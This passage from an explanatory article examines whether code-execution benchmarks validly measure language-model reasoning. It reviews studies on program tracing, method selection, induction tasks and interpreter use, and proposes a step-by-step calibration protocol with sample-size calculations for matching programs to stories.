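- **From 10 to 50:** The best reasoning models stayed above 60%, while ordinary models fell below 40% on paths with more than 30.
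- **More than 50:** Nearly all scores were below 40%, and the strongest models no longer clearly beat the weaker ones.

Longer paths therefore separated the models only up to a point, after which they were too hard for all of them.

The amount of help in the prompt mattered at least as much as path length. Wang and colleagues had labelled each pass through a loop with its number and each condition with its result. Removing the loop numbers lowered o4-mini's score from 65.6% to 50.3%. Removing the condition results as well lowered it to 20.0%, although the paths were still the same length.

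## Which parts of reasoning does executing a program leave out?

Executing a program leaves out most of what comes before the calculation, such as understanding a problem and finding a way to solve it. Whoever wrote the program has already done that work.

Simulating every step correctly is sufficient for solving many reasoning problems, as La Malfa and colleagues point out, but it is often unnecessary. This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000:

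```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 1001):
    total += i
```

A model that adds the integers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, gets each addition right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake would get the total right only 37% of the time. A model that knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can instead multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result to get 500,500. If the question came as a word problem, that model's weakness at long series of additions wouldn't matter.

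A model that fails to simulate a procedure may still be able to solve the problem another way, and one that simulates it well may not have been able to find the procedure itself. The premise supports only the narrower inference that if a model has a correct procedure and still gets the wrong answer, it made a mistake in carrying the procedure out.

### What the programmer has already decided

In a made-up word problem, Rosa takes the bus to work and back from Monday to Wednesday. On Tuesday evening she also takes the bus to the gym. A single ticket costs £2 and a day ticket costs £7. What is the least she can spend?

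```
total = 0
for rides in [2, 4, 2]:
    total += min(2 * rides, 7)   # the cheaper option
print(total)
```

The program adds 4, 7 and 4 and prints 15. A model could work that out without knowing what a bus is. To write the program, though, someone had to make several decisions:

| Part of the reasoning | What the programmer decided |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the story | Rosa goes home between work and the gym, so Tuesday has four rides, not three |
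| Using common knowledge | She comes home from the gym too, and a day ticket covers every ride that day |
| Choosing what to represent | Only the number of rides each day matters |
| Finding a method | Find the cheapest option for each day separately, then add |
| Searching | Make three comparisons instead of trying all eight combinations of tickets |

If Rosa goes to the gym straight from work, Tuesday has three rides and the answer is £14. The story can be read either way, like La Malfa and colleagues' story about buying apples on working days, but the program can be read only one way.

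A longer program could try all eight combinations. The model would then have to carry out a search, but it still wouldn't have to decide what to search through or when to stop.

La Malfa and colleagues concede that some reasoning tasks have no equivalent in code. Some code is also hard to turn into a story, such as the programs with logical "and" and "or" operations that they tested.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out programs that crash, so a model rarely has to notice when a procedure breaks down. In a word problem, a careful reader would similarly notice if Ann gave away seven apples when she had only five. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 predicted about 81% of ordinary outputs, but only about 15% of the errors when functions failed. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because the expected answer for 11 programs that looped forever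 was `TimeoutError`, which depended on the researchers' five-second limit.

### Supplying the method separately

These missing parts would matter less if models that execute programs well also handled them well. *AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It used a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,220 problems that included logic, planning and finding the best use of limited resources.

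They divided the work into three stages:

1. A specially trained copy of the model chose a method: reasoning in words, an ordinary program, or one of three kinds of specialised solver.
2. Another trained copy wrote an outline of the problem for that method. For a planning problem, this meant setting out the possible situations and actions.
3. An untrained copy wrote the solution, and software ran any program or solver it used.

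They also tested what happened without some of this help. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Who chose the method | Outline | All problems | Planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, answering directly | No | 38.4 | 0.0 |
| Trained model | No | 45.7 | 25.6 |
| Trained model | Yes | 72.9 | 91.5 |
| Researchers, from measured results | No | 55.5 | 11.0 |
| Researchers, from measured results | Yes | 84.5 | 91.6 |

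When the trained model chose the method, adding an outline raised the overall score from 45.7% to 72.9%. The same untrained copy of the model wrote the solutions in both cases, and the same software ran any programs, so the gain came from the outline. The effect is clearest in planning, which La Malfa and colleagues give as an example of high-order reasoning. Without an outline, the untrained model solved at most about a quarter of the planning problems, even when the method was chosen for it. A code execution test supplies both the method and the outline, so it would not reveal this weakness.

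The size of the gain is less certain, because the trained copies had practised on problems from the same sources as the test. On ten kinds of problem they hadn't practised, the system scored 73.3%, compared with 66.2% for the untrained model with its better prompt. The researchers also picked the method for each problem after seeing which had worked best.

Tong and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that wrote their own programs. When these programs were run, about 70% of the failures were wrong answers, not crashes or timeouts.

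### Finding an output, an input or a rule

Some researchers try to cover more of reasoning by changing what the model has to find. They borrow three terms from logic: deduction, abduction and induction. Take a function that removes the last two numbers from a list:

```
def f(numbers):
    return numbers[:-2]
```

- Deduction is output prediction: from the input `[4, 8, 7]`, the model must get `[4]`.
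- Abduction is input prediction: from the output `[4]`, it must find an input such as `[4, 0, 0]`.
- In induction, the model gets only examples of inputs and outputs, and must find the function.

Like CRUXEval, *Absolute Zero* separates predicting a program's output from finding an input that produces a given output. It calls the first task deduction and the second abduction, but these names somewhat overstate what the model does. Deduction in mathematics includes deciding which step to take next, whereas a program already specifies every step. Abduction usually means finding the best explanation, but CRUXEval accepts any input that produces the output.

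Induction is the closest of the three to finding a method. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Reflective Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment*, gave GPT-4o examples of the function above, including these:

```
[0, 8, 3, 9] → [0, 8]
[6, 1]       → []
[4, 8, 7]    → [4]
```

GPT-4o's first rule was mostly about where the number 9 appeared, and it failed on the first example. After feedback, the model wrote a function that removed the last two numbers but returned an empty list if fewer than two remained. As printed, this function fixes the first example but breaks the third, because it turns `[4, 8, 7]` into an empty list. Zhao, Ji and colleagues nevertheless present it as a success. Finding the right function was the hard part, since executing either one on these lists would be easy.

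They tested four models on all three kinds of task. For induction, the table gives the share of problems on which a model's program worked for every new example:

| Model | Predict output (CRUXEval) | Find input (CRUXEval) | Find rule for lists | Find rule for small grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 73.6% | 39.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-max | 81.1% | 75.1% | 30.0% | 3.8% |
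| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.3% | 53.1% | 26.8% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o was the best at predicting outputs, Qwen-max at finding inputs, and Claude at finding rules for lists. The three models' scores on inputs are close enough that their order could be due to chance. On programs from LiveCodeBench, Llama found 38.2% of the inputs but predicted only 7.8% of the outputs. This gap is harder to explain, but the marking software may have rejected some correct answers.

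The low scores for finding rules reflect more than the difficulty of induction, because these tasks used different problems from CRUXEval and gave no credit unless a model got eight new lists or three new grids right. Still, a score of 89% on predicting outputs would have been a very poor guide to how often GPT-4o could find a rule.

GPT-4o sometimes did better without writing down a rule. On list functions, it got 64.9% of new outputs right when it predicted them directly from the examples, compared with 44.9% when it wrote a program for Python to run. It therefore did not always need to write out a procedure, even for problems whose answers were produced by one.

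### Two questions about the same program

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *The Path Not Taken* by giving the model two tasks for each of 445 programs. The model first had to list the lines that would run for a given input, then change the input so that a particular unused part of the program would run. Neither task required the model to give the program's output.

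The table shows results for five of the 13 models on the 298 programs from CRUXEval. The last column multiplies the first two scores, which gives the share of programs on which a model would get both questions right if its success on one were unrelated to its success on the other:

| Model | Lines that run | Changed input | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
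| Grok-4 | 85.6% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

Models score lower when they must answer both questions correctly, as Hasanov and colleagues emphasise, but that would happen with almost any two tests. The close match between the last two columns is more surprising. Gemini got both questions right for 51.0% of programs, barely above the 48.6% expected by chance. If its successes had overlapped as much as possible, the figure would have been 67.4%. Knowing that a model could follow a program's path therefore revealed very little about whether it could redirect that path.

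Random variation in a model's answers could hide part of a real connection. The first question also required an exact list of line numbers, so a model could follow the program correctly and then miscount a line. Across models, the two scores do rise together, as Gu and colleagues found for predicting inputs and outputs. A tester could use one question to rank models roughly, but not to predict which programs a model will handle.

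On 47 more complicated programs, GPT-5 Mini listed the right lines 36.2% of the time but found a suitable input 83.0% of the time. To find an input that reaches one part of a program, a model may need to work out only the conditions that lead there, not the rest of the run.

### Is it fair to take away the interpreter?

Many models now have an interpreter, so a critic could say that testing them without one is like testing accountants without calculators.

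Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, provide some support for this view. They gave four ordinary models a Python interpreter and up to ten turns to use it. In one version, each model also saw two of its own earlier solutions, chosen because they had helped it solve other problems. Zhang and colleagues compared these models with related reasoning models that had no interpreter. None of the eight tasks involved predicting a program's output. The average scores were:

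| Task | Ordinary model | With interpreter | With interpreter and examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tasks | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Story comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |

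With both kinds of help, the ordinary models beat the reasoning models on average, so a model can do well on many reasoning tasks without being good at long unaided calculation. But the interpreter alone added less than two points. The models also had to learn when a program would help and what it should do, which a code execution test doesn't measure.

The examples didn't produce the whole gain either. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 44.7 on its own, 50.1 with examples of reasoning in words, and 70.1 with the interpreter and examples of using it.

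The interpreter was more useful for some tasks than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash relied mainly on code in about 80% of the logic puzzles but rarely used any for story comprehension. On competition mathematics, the reasoning models stayed 23 points ahead. The comparison doesn't show how well they would have done with an interpreter of their own.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* argues for taking the interpreter away because this separates the model's ability from that of the software around it. It adds that people who check software for errors often need to know a variable's value at a particular point. A model that can work out such values may be able to help before anyone runs the code.

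Giving a model an interpreter can also hide weaknesses in how it reads code. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) compared how well models found faults in original programs and in rewritten versions that behaved the same way. Letting the models run the programs nearly closed the gap in accuracy between the two versions. Running the programs is useful for fixing faults, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model understood the rewritten code.

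Taking away a model's interpreter is an artificial handicap if the goal is to predict what an agent with tools can do. But much reasoning is never written as a program. A model following a long negotiation, for example, has to remember which offers still stand, and it may have no code to run. Unaided execution is a reasonable way to test whether a model can keep exact track of changes over many steps. It doesn't test whether the model can recognize which remarks count as offers, which the negotiation also requires.

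### Mathematical proofs and simple mistakes

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). In October 2026, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, even with high reasoning, wrongly answered about a third of the questions about values inside a loop.

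Comparing the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol does not show that exact execution has little to do with difficult reasoning, because the agents had far more time and may have used a different model. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they spent 880,000 agent-hours on one problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol had at most an hour per question, one attempt and no tools.

A proof checker also makes mistakes matter less, because it can reject every failed attempt. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. A model with the same 1% success rate on an execution test that marks one attempt per question would score 1%.

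The contrast therefore suggests only that a system can solve very hard problems even if its models make mistakes in long unaided calculations. To find out how closely the two abilities are related, researchers would have to test the same models on proofs and programs of varying difficulty, with the same tools and budget for both.

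## How can one check that a code execution benchmark is valid for a given claim?

A tester can check this by stating the claim precisely, deciding in advance which results would contradict it, and then looking for those results.

Most benchmark makers do little checking of this kind. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers had added synthetic examples to enlarge 47.5% of the benchmarks, so whether generated items are good substitutes matters well beyond code. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

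### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark makers. Each has a fairly direct application to code execution:

| Recommendation | What it means for code execution |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say whether the score should measure following a program, tracking changes in any format, or reasoning in general. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Keep the numbers small and the answer format simple, so that models don't lose marks for arithmetic or layout. |
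| Construct a representative dataset | Choose the proportions of loops, conditions and function calls deliberately, and check that the items aren't trivial. |
| Acknowledge the limitations of reusing datasets | Report scores on programs from HumanEval or LeetCode separately from scores on new ones. |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some program generators private, since developers can train on the output of a public one. |
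| Use statistical methods to compare models | Give the number of programs and the margin of error, and compare models on the same programs. |
| Conduct an error analysis | Count arithmetic slips, skipped updates, reversions and cut-off replies separately. |
| Justify construct validity | Show that scores on programs predict scores on the problems they are supposed to replace. |

Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They conclude that it is generally valid as a test of school maths, but that its makers should have been clearer about how the problems relate to logical reasoning. They also suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem requires. People who use code execution to measure reasoning make a similar but larger inference from task performance to reasoning, because a program doesn't even require the model to read a story.

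### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim is that a model follows a stated procedure exactly. Programs are stated procedures, so the tester doesn't need stories to support this claim. The tester must show that the model can execute many kinds of program, including unfamiliar and edited ones, without using a formula to skip steps.

A stronger claim is that the model keeps track of changing facts in a story. The program is then a substitute for the story, so the tester has to compare the model's performance on both, because a model that executes programs perfectly may still misread who gave what to whom.

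The strongest claim is that the model reasons well in general. To support it, code execution scores would have to predict results on many different reasoning tests, including ones where the model must find the method itself. They would also have to predict those results better than they predict results on, say, a test of geography knowledge.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives a reason to treat the claim about general reasoning differently: no single task is enough to measure reasoning. Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The top level is a general factor that explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The middle level contains broad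 capabilities, each of which covers many tasks. Reasoning is one of these capabilities, and it includes continuing sequences, judging logical arguments and planning.

On this view, code execution could be part of a reasoning benchmark but not all of it. Freiesleben would build a test for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the combined score relates to other capabilities as the theory predicts. For example, a reasoning score should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Code execution arguably fits under working memory at least as well as reasoning, since much of the work is keeping track of values as they change. Freiesleben acknowledges that the theory describes people, and that language models' abilities may be organised differently.

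If the results don't fit the theory, either the test or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben advises doubting the test first. A tester who only wants to replace story tasks with program tasks can largely avoid this problem. Both scores are observable, so the tester can check whether program scores predict story scores without defining reasoning.

### The protocol, step by step

Each step below ends with a result that would count against the claim. The comparisons with stories in steps 2 to 4 are unnecessary if the claim is only about following procedures.

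1. State the claim, the kinds of problem it covers, and the largest acceptable gap between code and words, such as 3 points. If the results fit only after the tester has narrowed the claim, the original claim has failed.
2. Build matched items. Generate the events first, then write them both as a story and as a program with the same number of relevant steps. People should solve a sample of the stories. If careful readers often get a different answer from the program's, the two versions aren't the same problem.
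3. Compare the versions item by item, giving each model every version at least twice, and then compare many models at one fixed difficulty. It is a bad sign if a model's answers to the program and the story disagree much more often than its two answers to the same program. It is also a bad sign if the best models on 30-step programs are not the best on 30-step stories.
4. Hold model size constant. If code scores no longer help to predict story scores among models of similar size, the benchmark adds little to what the size already indicates.
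5. Add mutated programs and newly sampled ones. If scores drop sharply after an edit that leaves a program about as hard as before, the model was probably relying on familiar code.
6. Ask for intermediate values, using questions that people have checked for ambiguity. A model that often gets the output right and these values wrong may be good at predicting outputs, but the tester can't claim that it follows the procedure.
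7. Withhold whole families of programs from release. If new models improve only on the published families, practice is the likeliest explanation.
8. Fix the token budget, reasoning mode and tools before the first run, and report them. If doubling the budget changes which model comes out ahead, the original ranking partly reflected the budget.
9. Leave out difficulty levels where every model passes or every model fails, but report that they exist. If the agreement between code and words disappears without them, it came from items that were simply very easy or very hard.
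10. Repeat the comparison for each generation of models. If the link between code and stories weakens, the earlier validation no longer applies.

The stories need some of the same protection as the programs, because a model could answer a familiar riddle from memory just as it could recite the output of a familiar sorting routine. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to prevent this. It describes invented languages to models without giving examples, and the languages' rules conflict with common patterns in real text. A model that relied only on those patterns would tend to get the answer wrong. A tester could write stories in the same way, for instance about a place where people pay to give goods away.

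The tester should also check that the protocol can detect a mismatch. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks from earlier work on AI outputs. One compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and the other uses cases with a known difference. For code execution, a tester could give the model the same program twice, then pair some programs with stories that have five extra trades. The comparison should find no gap in the first case and a clear gap in the second.

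### Does the code score add anything?

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) does something close to step 4 for a different substitute that is also easy to produce. Researchers often test models in languages such as Swedish or Estonian with a machine translation of MMLU, an academic exam originally in English. The paper compares these translations with tests that people wrote in the language itself. It makes seven such comparisons, each with 29 models, across five Nordic and Baltic languages.

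They first predicted each model's score on the original-language test from its size and its score on a reading test in that language. They then added its score on the translated exam and checked whether the prediction improved. The equivalent for code execution would be:

```
without code:  story score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score
with code:     story score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score
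                             + d × code score
```

The numbers *a* to *d* are those that best fit the data. If the second prediction is clearly more accurate than the first, code scores provide information about story scores that size and reading ability don't.

The results show why a high correlation isn't enough:

| Original-language test | Rank correlation with the translated exam | Extra variation explained |
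|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 0.9 points |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 points (not significant) |

The translated exam predicted how models ranked on the Danish citizenship test almost as well as it predicted their ranking on the Swedish exams. But for the Danish test, it added almost nothing to what model size and reading ability already predicted. Someone who checked only the correlation would have thought the translated exam was a good substitute for both.

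Thellmann and colleagues also repeated each analysis 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time. The result for the Danish test was no longer statistically significant when they left out any one of the Llama, Qwen or Cohere families. Four of the seven comparisons passed all their checks, two passed only some, and the one about Swedish facts failed. Code execution studies need the model-family check at least as much, since seven of the 15 models that Chen and colleagues compared were related to Code Llama.

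The questions about Swedish facts in the failed comparison were also the only ones without multiple-choice answers, so the format may have caused some of the mismatch. Anyone comparing programs with stories should therefore use exactly the same answer format for both.

This method is harder to apply to the strongest models because their developers often don't publish the models' sizes. A tester could instead use scores on a general knowledge test, much as Thellmann and colleagues added scores on the English exam in a further check.

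Even a good result would apply mainly to the models in the study. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. A sample of 29 models is therefore not like a random sample of people, and conclusions from it may not hold for later models.

### How many pairs of items?

Suppose the tester wants to detect a 3-point difference between a model's scores on programs and on the matching stories. Because each story has its own program, only the pairs where the model gets one version right and the other wrong provide evidence of a difference. The number of pairs required is approximately:

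```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ²
  = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.03²
  ≈ 870
```

Here *D* is the share of pairs on which the two versions disagree, assumed here to be 10%, and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference. About 87 of the 870 pairs should be disagreements, and a 3-point difference would split them roughly 57 to 30.

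This is a special case of a formula from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller's example comparing two models uses different assumptions and gets 969 questions for the same 3-point difference, so around a thousand is typical.

The answer depends heavily on how often the versions disagree:

| Pairs that disagree | Pairs to detect 3 points | Pairs to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 |
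| 20% | 1,740 | 630 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 940 |

A disagreement rate of 10% is probably too low an assumption for the most useful items. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks, including CRUXEval, and found that two models with the same accuracy *p* typically disagreed on about *p*(1 − *p*) of the questions. Wang's mathematical explanation implies that a single model would disagree with itself about as often if it answered the same questions twice. That is about 10% of questions for a model that scores 89%, but 25% for one that scores 50%. At 50% accuracy, where items are best at separating models, the tester would need about 2,180 pairs, even if the program and the story were perfectly interchangeable.

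Asking each question several times reduces this randomness. If the model answers every version four times and the tester averages the results, about 545 pairs are enough in the same ideal case. The total number of answers stays the same, but the tester needs only a quarter as many stories, which helps if people have to write them by hand. Repeating questions can't remove real differences in difficulty between a particular program and its story, so those still require more pairs.

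On CRUXEval, Wang found that lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, reduced the variation between answers to the same question but left the total uncertainty about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, partly because it can change the score the tester is trying to measure.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester makes 870 pairs by giving each of 87 programs ten inputs, a model that misreads one program may get all ten of its pairs wrong. Miller found that on one reading test, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the usual estimate. With an error that large, testers would need nine times as many pairs to reach the precision that the usual estimate implies. Testers should therefore treat a program, its inputs, its edited versions and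 its stories as a single group when they calculate uncertainty.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that the two versions are equally hard. For example, a study with 50 pairs would usually miss a 3-point difference. To support the claim, the tester should show that the gap is smaller than the limit set in step 1. If the true gap is zero and 10% of pairs disagree, the tester needs about 950 pairs to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 3 points in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of equivalence test, with the limits fixed in advance.

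### If testers need stories anyway, why use code?

A critic could object that this protocol requires the work that code tasks were supposed to avoid. If a person takes ten minutes to write and check a story, 870 stories take 145 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Testing 29 models on both versions, twice each, then requires about 101,000 answers. By that point, the tester has a story benchmark and could use it instead of the code tasks.

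The usual reply is that the stories are needed only for calibration. The tester measures once, on a limited sample, how code scores relate to story scores, and then relies on code. This fits the more cautious of La Malfa and colleagues' descriptions of their proposal, in which synthetic tests are a "scalable complement" to problems written by people.

The benefit is small, though, for a model in the calibration sample. If a model scores about 50% on 870 stories, the tester can estimate its story score to within about 3.3 points from those stories alone. Adding 9,600 programs, and using the 870 program-story pairs to correct for the gap between code and words, improves this to about 2.3 points if the model gets only one of the two right in 10% of pairs. More programs would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the gap.

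Most of the saving comes from models outside the sample. A developer might calibrate on a few versions of a model, then test a hundred more during training with programs alone. This works only if the gap between code scores and story scores is about the same for all of them. La Malfa and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since GPT-4 did better on the longer trading stories and GPT-4o did better on the matching programs. Before relying on code alone, the tester should leave one family of models at a time out of the calibration, predict its story scores from its code scores, and check that the errors stay within the limit.

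A reasonable calibration sample would therefore have about 900 independent pairs for each family of programs, or about 4,500 for the five families that La Malfa and colleagues used. It would need more if the versions disagree on more than 10% of pairs. It should also cover at least a few dozen models from different developers. Templates could supply most of the trading stories with little effort, but the calibration would then apply only to stories that read like the templates. The sample has to include stories as people normally write them to support a claim about such stories.

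The tester would have to renew the sample for every new generation of models, and whenever a developer starts training on code execution. Training on Meta's execution traces greatly improved output prediction but not the ability to fix software, so a calibration between those two tests made before that training would have been badly wrong afterwards. At the current pace of releases, the tester would probably need new stories every few months. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend practices for testing AI, also treats results as provisional, and its framework covers what happens to a test after its release.

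Detecting that the relationship has changed takes more data than measuring it once. With 10% disagreement, 870 pairs are enough to detect a 3-point gap in one model. To detect that the gap has changed by 3 points since the previous generation, the tester needs about 1,740 pairs for each generation, because both measurements are uncertain. About 300 pairs could serve as a quick check between renewals, but would reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

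No one knows how long a calibration would stay valid. Even the 10% in the calculation is a guess, because the paired experiments so far don't give item-by-item results. A gap measured on short trading stories may also differ for long documents, where a model has to find the relevant facts before tracking them.
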